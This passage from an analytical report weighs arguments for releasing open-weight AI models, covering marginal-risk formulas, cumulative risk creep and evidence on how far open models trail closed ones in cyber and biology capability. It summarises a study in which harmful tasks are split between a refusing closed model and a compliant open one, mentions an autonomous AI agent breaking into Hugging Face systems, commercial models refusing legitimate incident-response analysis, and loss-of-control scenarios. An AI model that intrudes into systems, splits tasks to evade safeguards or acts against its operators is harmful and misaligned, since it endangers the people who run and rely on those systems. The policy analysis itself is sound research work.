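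In December 2025, four months after the release, OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, partly because models could now work on their own for longer (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Poor persistence had been one of gpt-oss's main weaknesses on the same kind of task. In biology, SecureBio has since reported that frontier models have surpassed human-expert baselines.

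These later results are about the most capable models, and they do not show how much open-weight models have improved on gpt-oss. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking had largely caught up with gpt-oss in biology before OpenAI released it.

Wallace and colleagues expected release decisions to become harder as models improved. They wrote that if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High capability level. Releasing models safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users retraining a model for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. They judged the marginal risk from gpt-oss to be small, but urged developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or Critical levels without any one release making a clear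 jump.

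## Does one more release matter if similar models are already available?

Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk from gpt-oss to be small, partly because two rival models came out while OpenAI was still assessing it. Supporters of open weights often argue from cases like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a popular version, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". On this view, bad people will get open-weight models regardless, and good people can use them for defence.

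The argument that one more release has a negligible effect is serious only when the model is close to what people can already download. If the argument were merely that somebody would have built the model eventually, it could excuse publishing one far more dangerous than any other.

### Lead multiplied by time

Suppose attackers always use the most capable model they can get. A new release then helps them only by the difference between it and the model they would otherwise have used. The help lasts until another developer publishes a model just as good, because from then on they would have had the same ability anyway. In symbols, if L is the new model's lead over the next-best available model and T is the time until another developer matches it:

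added capability = L × T

Suppose a new open-weight model scores 43 on a test of dangerous ability when the best downloadable model scores 40. If a rival publishes an equal model four months later, the release adds three points for four months, or 3 × 4 = 12 point-months. A one-point lead that lasts a year adds the same amount.

To estimate the resulting harm, we need to know how many people attempt an attack and how much each extra point on the test raises their chance of success. Suppose ten groups a month attempt some attack, and the test score equals their percentage chance of success. Over four months, an average of 16 of the 40 attempts would succeed with the older model and 17.2 with the new one, so the release causes 1.2 additional successful attacks. From the fifth month it causes no more, although its weights stay public forever.

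On this argument, irreversibility matters less if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model. The developer can't recall its own model, but nobody could recall the rival's either, so withholding would have delayed the danger by only four months.

Nobody knows the date of the match in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats it as random, with a constant chance of arriving in any given month. If λ is the rate at which an attacker obtains a substitute, the probability of still having none after time t is e^(−λt). A release that offers an uplift of q therefore adds, on average, q × e^(−λt) at time t. With an average wait of four months, a three-point lead shrinks to 1.1 points after four months and 0.15 points after a year. Adding up these amounts over all future time gives q/λ, the lead multiplied by the average wait, which is again 12 point-months.

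The formula therefore still works when the date is uncertain, provided the developer uses the average wait rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival matches the model in two months and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does for five years. Two months is by far the most likely wait, but the average is 7.8 months, so the release adds about 23 point-months rather than the six that a two-month wait would give.

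### Who has to wait

It is too crude to assume that everyone would wait equally long for a substitute if a model were withheld. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal a closed model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or train its own model on a hosted model's answers. A small organisation trying to protect its network usually can't do any of these. Commey therefore gives each group its own rate of obtaining an adequate substitute. In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years, so withholding a model delays defenders longer. Commey assumed these figures rather than measuring them.

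If they are anywhere near right, withholding a model may achieve little and also do harm. Commey discusses a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on the company's own machines, and used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey cautions that accounts of the incident do not establish how much GLM 5.2 itself contributed.

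But examples of useful open models aren't enough to justify another release. If rival models can replace the new one for attackers, they can often replace it for honest users too. If GLM 5.2 had not existed, Hugging Face might have used another open-weight model. The benefit of one more release is therefore also the model's lead over its rivals multiplied by how long that lead lasts, and a developer that counts rival models when estimating the harm must also count them when estimating the benefit.

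The effect of another release depends on whether defenders or sophisticated adversaries have fewer alternatives. Commey shows that if a model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more to defenders' expected capability whenever defenders find substitutes more slowly. But if adversaries would wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders eight months, then a year after release the model has added 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability as to defenders'.

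The estimate is less favorable to release when the attackers are opportunistic. They mostly use whatever is easy to get, and may have no other way to gain the extra three points. For them λ is close to zero, so the release adds nearly its whole uplift, and continues to do so long after a better-resourced group would have found a substitute.

### Whether attackers would switch

Williams and colleagues examined a related excuse, in which a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor has an equally capable model with weaker ones. They argue that the total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. If a developer publishes weights because a rival already has, the same conditions must hold for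 the release to add no misuse risk.

The formula measures the lead over the next-best model available, but an attacker can only use a model they have heard of. Suppose the existing model that scores 40 is obscure, and an attacker is using a famous one that scores 30. If a well-known company then publishes a model that scores 43, the attacker gains 13 points instead of 3. Skilled attackers probably follow new releases closely, so the formula is likely to understate the gain most for amateurs.

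Williams and colleagues think switching between models is probably easy in most cases, but it isn't when the models need very different hardware. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and recommended running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Gpt-oss-120b runs on one. Someone with a single chip can download Kimi K3 but can't run it, and if they use the hosted version, the company can watch what they do. The developer of a compact model therefore can't cite Kimi K3 as proof that everyone already has the capabilities it is about to release.

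Price matters for similar reasons. Commey reports estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, for one long attempt at attacking a simulated network. At advertised prices, the attempt would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Anthropic's model would cost as much as about 70 with DeepSeek's. These figures exclude labour and other expenses, and they don't mean that the models are equally likely to succeed. But if a cheap model and an expensive one each succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts, 70 independent attempts with the cheap model would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1 per cent for a single attempt with the expensive one. Releasing the cheap model would then add a great deal, even though it performs no better per attempt.

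The new model must also be no easier to adapt than the older one. As Tse and colleagues note, comparing models on release day doesn't show how much harm may follow. If retraining would raise the new model's score from 43 to 50 and the older model's from 40 to 42, the relevant lead is eight points rather than three. A developer can find this out only by retraining both models, and OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss's rivals.

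### Models used together

An attacker with access to two models can use each for the steps it does best. Suppose a task has two steps, and the existing model succeeds at the first 80 per cent of the time and at the second 10 per cent of the time, while the new model's rates are reversed. If success at one step does not affect the other, each model alone completes the task 8 per cent of the time, so the new model is no better on its own. An attacker who uses each model for its stronger step succeeds 64 per cent of the time.

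Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found effects of this kind in experiments. They divided harmful tasks between a strong closed model, which refused harmful requests, and a weaker open one, which mostly did not. The strong model did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weak model did the rest. On one programming task, a pair of models succeeded 43 per cent of the time, although neither exceeded about 3 per cent alone. Giving every part of the divided task to the same model did not produce a similar jump, so the gain came from combining the two.

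Other pairs gained much less. One of the open models succeeded about 25 per cent of the time alone and 31 per cent with its best partner. Jones and colleagues also used another language model to judge the results, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

A better open-weight model near the frontier can make existing closed models more useful to attackers, even if it is weaker than all of them. These experiments combined the closed model's ability with the open model's compliance, and success generally rose when either improved. A developer therefore can't establish that its release adds nothing just by pointing to a stronger closed model. That argument is safer when the existing substitute is another open-weight model with nearly the same strengths, because an attacker then has little to gain from using both.

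### Rivals who build on the release

The formula also treats rivals' progress as unaffected by the release, which is doubtful when the weights are open. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Meta and Microsoft also signed, praises open weights because organisations can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch", and says this creates rivalry among model developers.

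If they are right, a release may also lead to more dangerous models sooner. Suppose that without the release, the best downloadable model would score 40 now, 43 after four months and 46 after ten. The release makes a model that scores 43 available immediately, which adds the same 12 point-months as before. If it also helps a rival reach 46 two months earlier, it adds another six. The total is then 18 point-months, so the developer's estimate of 12 was a third too low.

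Astral Codex Ten doubts that open weights give rivals so much help. Its author once feared that anyone with a leading model could become a leading developer, but now thinks people can use such a model and "not improve upon it", because progress depends so heavily on computing power. The two views are partly compatible, since a start-up may be able to adapt a model for a new purpose without being able to build a better general one. The letter's signatories also have a commercial interest in open models, and they do not measure how much sooner anyone's next model arrives. Open weights probably give rivals some help, but nobody has shown how much.

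### Accidents do not wait for an attacker

Someone who wants to do harm can pick the best model available, so releasing another that is no better may add nothing. With accidents, the total harm depends on how many people use an unsafe model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that offer bad health advice or assist a suicide attempt. A second unsafe model adds to the harm if it attracts new users or replaces something safer, but it adds little if it only takes users from a model that is just as bad.

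They are more worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. If one model carries a 1 per cent chance of such an event, a second, independent model would nearly double the total, to 1.99 per cent, and ten would bring it to about 9.6 per cent. The tenth might be no more capable than the other nine, so the formula for misuse would give zero, but it would still add about 0.9 percentage points to the risk of loss of control.

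That calculation treats each model as an independent chance of failure. Models built with similar methods may share faults, in which case an extra one adds less risk. Williams and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control, though no evidence yet shows how likely that is. With open weights, it isn't clear how to count the models, because users retrain one release into thousands of versions, and any of those changes could introduce a new fault.

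### Two identical releases on one day

Even if every condition holds, the formula can give a strange result. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 40, and on the same day two developers publish identical models that score 55. If either developer had held back, the public would still have had a model that scores 55. By the formula, each release therefore added nothing, although together they raised the best available score by 15 points. Philosophers call this outcome overdetermined because either release alone would have been enough to cause it.

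A gap between the releases barely changes the result. If one developer publishes a month after the other, the earlier release adds 15 points for one month, or 15 point-months, and the later one adds none. But compared with both developers holding back, the two releases together give the public 15 more points of dangerous capability over a year, or 180 point-months. Calculating each release's effect separately therefore misses 165 point-months.

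*Shapley values* (2019), an essay on how to divide credit and blame, illustrates the same puzzle with OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model. In its example, ten people each publish a copy, and any one copy is enough to cause the full damage of 10 million units. Each person's individual effect is zero, because the other nine would have published anyway.

The essay's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result into shares that always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could have acted. With our two developers, whichever goes first adds 15 points and the other adds none, so each has a Shapley value of 7.5. The method assigns each of the ten people who published GPT-2 a tenth of the damage.

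This corrects the accounting, but it doesn't show what a developer's decision would change. A developer with a share of 7.5 points still prevents nothing if it alone withholds its model. Whether that share should count against it depends on how responsibility for joint harm is assigned, and the law sometimes looks beyond the difference one party made. Williams and colleagues describe someone who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal disease. No single company's precautions would have saved the worker, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable.

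### A small margin on a large total

A small increase in risk can also be misleading when the risk is already very high. Suppose up to three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first system built decides the outcome. It has a 10 per cent chance of being safe enough not to kill everyone, in which case it also prevents later systems from doing so. The chance of catastrophe is then 90 per cent of the chance that at least one developer succeeds.

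| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer is as reckless as the first, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by only 2.88 points, from 86.4 to 89.28 per cent, because the other two have left so little chance of survival for it to reduce. If it alone withdrew, the chance of catastrophe would still be 86.4 per cent.

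Applied to the world's population, a risk of 2.88 percentage points amounts to more than 200 million expected deaths, which is not small by any ordinary standard. The negligible-effect argument can show that a developer's contribution is small compared with the existing danger, but if the possible harm is great enough, even a relatively small contribution can be a good reason not to release.

The example also leaves out any effect the developers have on one another. If a third competitor made everyone hurry, and the chance that the winning system was safe fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 94.2 per cent. The third competitor would have added nearly eight percentage points.

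Real open-weight models can also differ only slightly while all scoring highly, though the tests used to compare them are far removed from this scenario. Zhang notes that on one of the biology tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss, the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Gpt-oss and its open-weight rivals scored close together on that test, so any of their developers could have pointed to the others and accurately called its own lead slight. But a slight lead doesn't show whether the public should have near-expert help with such work at all.

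## How can small increases add up to a large one?

Suppose every developer's policy allows it to publish a model's weights if the model is at most 2 per cent more dangerous than the best one the public can download. The first developer finds that its model is 2 per cent more dangerous, so it publishes the weights. Attackers can now use that model, so it becomes the baseline for the second developer, which also finds an increase of 2 per cent and publishes. The third developer starts from the second one's model, and so on. Every developer follows the rule and reports its tests accurately, but none has to check how much the danger has grown since the first release.

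### Ten releases a year

Set the risk before the first release at 100. If every developer uses its full allowance, each release multiplies the risk by 1.02, so after n releases it stands at:

100 × 1.02^n

With ten releases a year, the risk is about 22 per cent higher after one year and 81 per cent higher after three. It doubles after about 35 releases, or three and a half years.

Under a fixed baseline with the same tolerance, every developer compares its model with the original 100. The first can publish a model at 102. Later developers can match it but not exceed it, so the total increase never passes 2 per cent. This assumes that everyone follows the rule and that the risk depends only on the most dangerous model available.

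| Releases | Moving baseline, 2 per cent more each time | Moving baseline, 2 points more each time | Fixed baseline, 2 per cent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 10 | 122 | 120 | 102 |
| 30 | 181 | 160 | 102 |
| 50 | 269 | 200 | 102 |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. That is right if the allowed increase is a percentage of the current risk, because each increase can be larger than the last. If developers instead state the allowed increase as a fixed amount, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends for added risk in general, the total risk grows more slowly but still has no limit.

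These figures show what the rule permits, which may be more than developers do. If technical progress would make the best open-weight model only 5 per cent more dangerous in a year, the risk rises by 5 per cent and the unused allowance has no effect. If developers could build much more dangerous models, the rule slows the increase in risk but does not stop it.

### Smaller steps and more developers

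A developer can get round a limit on each release by releasing more often. Suppose its new model scores 110 and the best available model scores 100. A rule that allows increases of up to 2 per cent would block the new model, but the developer could first publish four weaker versions that score about 102, 104, 106 and 108. The new model would then be less than 2 per cent above the best available one. If the developer published one version a week, the rule would delay the new model by a month.

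The number of developers matters too. If ten companies each release one model a month, and each release raises the risk by 1 per cent, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by about 10 per cent a month. After a year and 120 releases, the risk is 3.3 times its original level. One company releasing one model a month would have raised it by about 13 per cent.

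That calculation assumes that each company builds on the one before. If all ten publish equally capable models on the same day each month, the best available model improves by only 1 per cent a month, and the danger from misuse rises by about 13 per cent over the year, the same as with one company. Real releases would probably fall between these two cases.

### Boiling frogs and risk creep

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, citing a 2024 report by Seger and O'Dell for the think tank Demos, calls this kind of accumulation a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating up. To avoid this, it says, companies or regulators must first set a stable threshold for tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk with it. In the example above, a threshold of 120 would block the tenth release, even though that release adds the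 same percentage as the first.

Other industries have limits of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite an aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If a plant started at the lower limit and each modification made it 2 per cent riskier, it would exceed the upper limit at the 233rd modification. Each increase would look trivial compared with the previous level of risk, but an inspector who checked the plant against both limits could see how much the risk had grown in total.

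Absolute risk from AI is so hard to estimate that developers would probably have to set such a threshold as a score on tests of dangerous capability. Ziosi and colleagues caution that capability criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal. With a fixed score, developers would still see a rise in capability that they could miss by comparing a model only with last month's.

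The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for small increases in risk that compound even though no single model crosses a threshold for "net new" risk. It leaves open which baseline to use, but says a common industry practice would help. As one approach, it suggests that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same.

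Holding a company to the industry's current standard would discourage it from doing less than its rivals, but would do little to stop a cascade of open-weight releases. Two models with identical safeguards can differ greatly in what an attacker can do once those safeguards are gone. The industry standard can also fall if enough companies relax their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that small increases can add up to substantial overall risk, but does not prescribe a response. Tse and colleagues share the concern and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. OpenAI gave a similar warning in its study of gpt-oss.

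Williams and colleagues distinguish the slow accumulation from a faster "race to the bottom", in which one company weakens its safeguards and others quickly follow. A moving baseline has the same problem when developers publish weights. Suppose one developer ignores the 2 per cent rule and publishes a model with a risk of 130. Because that model still raises the baseline, everyone else can obey the rule and publish at up to 132.6. After ten more releases, the risk could reach 158.

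All these warnings rely mainly on the logic of the comparison. The danger accumulates only if several conditions hold, and some of them may not.

### When the tolerance is zero

A cascade can happen only if each release is allowed to add some risk. If no release may add any, the multiplier is 1.00 rather than 1.02, and the risk stays at 100 after any number of releases. This is the main attraction of the no-uplift rule, but a developer can enforce it only as precisely as it can measure uplift.

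With 100 volunteers in each group, an uplift study has the 14-point margin of error described earlier. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by two in 100. A developer that publishes whenever it finds "no significant increase" will publish about 95 per cent of the time. A stricter developer might publish only if the group with the new model does no better, but it would still publish about 40 per cent of the time because of random variation. After ten releases, the success rate could rise from 40 to 60 in 100 without any study finding a significant increase. A study of the same size that compared the tenth model with the one available before the first would probably detect the increase.

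A no-uplift rule based on an overall score can also allow increases in individual skills. Suppose the best available model scores 50 on each of two dangerous skills. One developer publishes a model that scores 60 on the first and 40 on the second, and another publishes a model with those scores reversed. All three models average 50, so neither release breaks the rule. But an attacker who uses each new model for its stronger skill can now get 60 on both. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to each skill separately.

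### When harm does not rise in step with capability

So far the tolerance has applied directly to risk, but developers mostly measure capability, and harm may rise more slowly or much faster.

The total harm may level off if something other than the model holds attackers back. Suppose an attack needs both a workable plan and controlled materials, and only one group in ten can get the materials. If better models raise the share of groups with a workable plan from 50 to 100 per cent, the share that can carry out the attack rises from 5 to 10 per cent. After that, even if models keep improving in small steps, the harm from this attack stops growing unless they also start helping people get the materials.

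Harm rises much faster than capability if a task has many steps and a mistake at any one of them ruins the attempt. Suppose a novice using the best available model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of ten independent steps. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. If each new release raises the chance at every step by 2 per cent of its previous value, then after 30 releases the novice has about a 91 per cent chance at each step and a 37 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The first release adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of completing the task, and the thirtieth adds nearly 7.

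Reliability at each step rose by 81 per cent over those releases, but the chance of a successful attack rose about 380-fold. A 2 per cent limit on the test score therefore does not limit the added risk to 2 per cent. If the developers could have measured the chance of completing the whole task, limiting its rise to one percentage point per release would have stopped the series before the largest increases, whereas a limit on the score for individual steps would have allowed every release. The small effects of early releases are poor evidence that later ones will have small effects too.

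### When defences improve between releases

The first *International AI Safety Report* says that better defences and greater resilience could keep marginal risk low even as uplift from AI models increases. For example, companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and defenders can use AI to detect intrusions.

If ten releases a year each add 2 per cent to the risk, defences would have to cut it by about 18 per cent a year to cancel the increase. If defences cut it by 10 per cent a year, the risk would still rise by 32 per cent over three years, compared with 81 per cent if they did not improve at all. If they cut it by more than 18 per cent a year, the total risk would fall even though every release had added to it.

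Tse and colleagues think open-weight models can help with this by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run themselves. But they say the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than open-weight capabilities improve and reach attackers. The 2026 edition of the safety report leaves this open, but it describes known spending on resilience as small relative to investment in AI, and says many of the measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

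Defences may improve, which is a real objection to freezing capability at a past level. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a capability exceeds the risk threshold depends on how resilient society is at the time of release. A limit suited to 2023 could forbid a model that society can now withstand. But better defences are a weak reason to trust a moving baseline, because a developer that compares its model only with the previous release will still find a small increase and publish, even if defences have fallen behind.

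### When closed models set the pace

Much of the increase in risk might happen even if nobody published weights, because companies would still improve their closed models, and some attackers would get round the safeguards or steal the weights. Suppose the risk would rise from 100 to 150 over three years with closed models alone, and to 181 with open-weight releases as well. Stopping the releases would then prevent 31 of the 81 points of increase.

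Those 31 points still add danger when closed models are available, because the points represent the attacks that controls on hosted services would have stopped. The number will be small if those controls are weak, but if they work well, open-weight releases could account for most of the danger even though closed models are always more capable.

Closed models can also move the baseline for open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive scrutiny for an open-weight model that exceeds the closed frontier, and lighter measures for one well below it. Suppose the best closed model scores 55 this year and 90 next year. An open-weight model that scores 70 would get the most intensive scrutiny this year and much lighter measures next year, even though an attacker could do the same things with it. The comparison with closed models would not block its release next year, though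 Tse and colleagues' red lines still could.

The steps in a cascade of this kind can be large. A developer that uses closed models as its baseline can publish a model far more dangerous than anything the public can download and still report no added risk, as long as a closed model is equally capable. Developers could repeat this each time closed models advance.

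## Have open-weight models in fact advanced by small steps?

The record since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 may show open-weight models advancing through a series of small steps. But a few large jumps could account for most of the increase, in which case a rule about small steps would miss the decisions that mattered. Or open-weight models could be following closed ones with a lag, regardless of what anyone argues about added risk.

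### Eleven records in eighteen months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests of general ability into its Capabilities Index. It set the scale arbitrarily by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

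The table lists every open-weight model that set a new open-weight record between January 2025 and July 2026, based on scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Release | Model | Score | Gain | First closed model to score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 139.72 | 6.60 | o1, 1.1 months earlier |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 141.97 | 2.25 | o1, 5.3 months |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 Thinking | 144.77 | 2.80 | o3, 3.3 months |
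| 29 Sep 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 144.99 | 0.22 | o3, 5.5 months |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.11 | 1.12 | o3, 6.7 months |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 146.47 | 0.36 | o3, 7.5 months |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 148.22 | 1.75 | GPT-5, 5.7 months |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 150.85 | 2.63 | Gemini 3 Pro, 4.6 months |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 151.00 | 0.15 | Gemini 3 Pro, 5.0 months |
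| 16 Jun 2026 | Z.ai GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 1.02 | Gemini 3 Pro, 6.9 months |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.31 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months |

The date for Kimi K3 is when Moonshot began offering it on its own servers. Moonshot released the weights later in July. Epoch AI lists no access status for GLM-5.1. Excluding that model barely changes the results, since Kimi K2.6 would have set the record 13 days later with a gain of 2.78 points.

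The record has risen 24.2 points since DeepSeek's V3, the best open-weight model at the end of 2024. R1 and Kimi K3 accounted for about half of that. The other nine gains were all below three points, and three of them were below half a point. Kimi K3's jump also appears on Artificial Analysis's index, where it scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

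Most of the small gains are hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch AI gives each score a 90 per cent confidence interval, and only R1's and Kimi K3's intervals lie entirely above the previous record-holder's. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but a developer that compared its model only with the last record-holder would often have struggled to show any increase, even though the difference between R1 and GLM-5.2 is unmistakable.

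Closed models also advanced by small steps, so small steps alone are not evidence of a cascade. Between the release of o1 in December 2024 and June 2026, companies raised the record for closed models 11 times, by 1.8 points on average and never by more than 3.2. They weren't publishing weights, so they didn't need to justify a release by pointing to the last open-weight model. If several companies each release a few models a year, the record will usually rise in small steps, whatever their reasons for releasing them.

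We can also apply the earlier formula, lead multiplied by time, to the releases in the table. From R1-0528 to GLM-5.2, nine models in a row lost the record to another developer's model, after an average of 46 days and at most 70. Multiplying each model's gain by the time it held the record gives about two point-months per release. This assumes that withholding one model would not have delayed the next, which may be wrong if developers learn from one another's weights.

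By that measure, each of the nine releases added little, but together they raised the record by 12.3 points. If Epoch AI's rough conversion still holds, that is more than two doublings of the time horizon. On general ability, at least, the negligible-effect argument fairly described the individual releases but not their combined effect.

### Four months behind, or seven

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's leading open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the test scores many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it was ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

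That is a generous standard. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had previously estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It also warns that closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, although some of the difference may come from outside hosting services that run the open-weight models badly.

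For example, Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran its own tests. GLM-5.2 scored about 12 percentage points below Opus 4.8 on a public software test and 19 points below it on a private one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

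The main estimate for cybersecurity comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

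AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading closed model in cybersecurity at the time. So on this test, DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leading closed models, despite the headline range.

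AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. AISI did not tune the open-weight models to get the best out of them, so its results probably understate their ability slightly. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The networks have no active defenders, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

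Newer estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tests in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. A September test of visual reasoning about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture found a lag of about seven months. These estimates use different tests and methods, so they don't show whether the gap is widening.

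### The abilities that closed developers restricted

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos as a major advance in writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack.

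By June, Uren was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. Tests of Kimi K3 the following month suggest that his conclusion was premature. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choosing, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

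Kimi K3 came closer on AISI's simulated network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure these success rates precisely, but the one success shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once it has initial access.

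The institutes disabled the closed models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The comparison with GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight record-holder, matters more for a cascade. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 steps on the same network, so a single release raised the record from 11 steps to 17. The overall score on the exploit test, which also gives credit for partial progress, rose from 24 to 32 per cent. A developer applying a rule that allowed only small increases in dangerous ability could not easily have called these increases small.

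Then in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. The result can't be compared directly with the Chrome test, because the software and the task differed. But it makes Kimi K3's zero in July a poor guide to what open-weight models could do by the autumn.

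Open-weight models compare better with the closed models of 2025. Kimi K3 scores higher on Epoch AI's general index than any closed model released that year. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. It released GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, and by June 2026 GLM-5.2 could match that model on AISI's short tasks. Open-weight models have therefore probably reached the level of cyber ability that OpenAI was worried about, though in July 2026 the strongest was still well behind the leading closed models.

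There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured safeguards rather than ability. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3 now scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the general index, so the same doubt might apply to it. However, the institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 covers only cybersecurity.

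### Who has used the argument in public?

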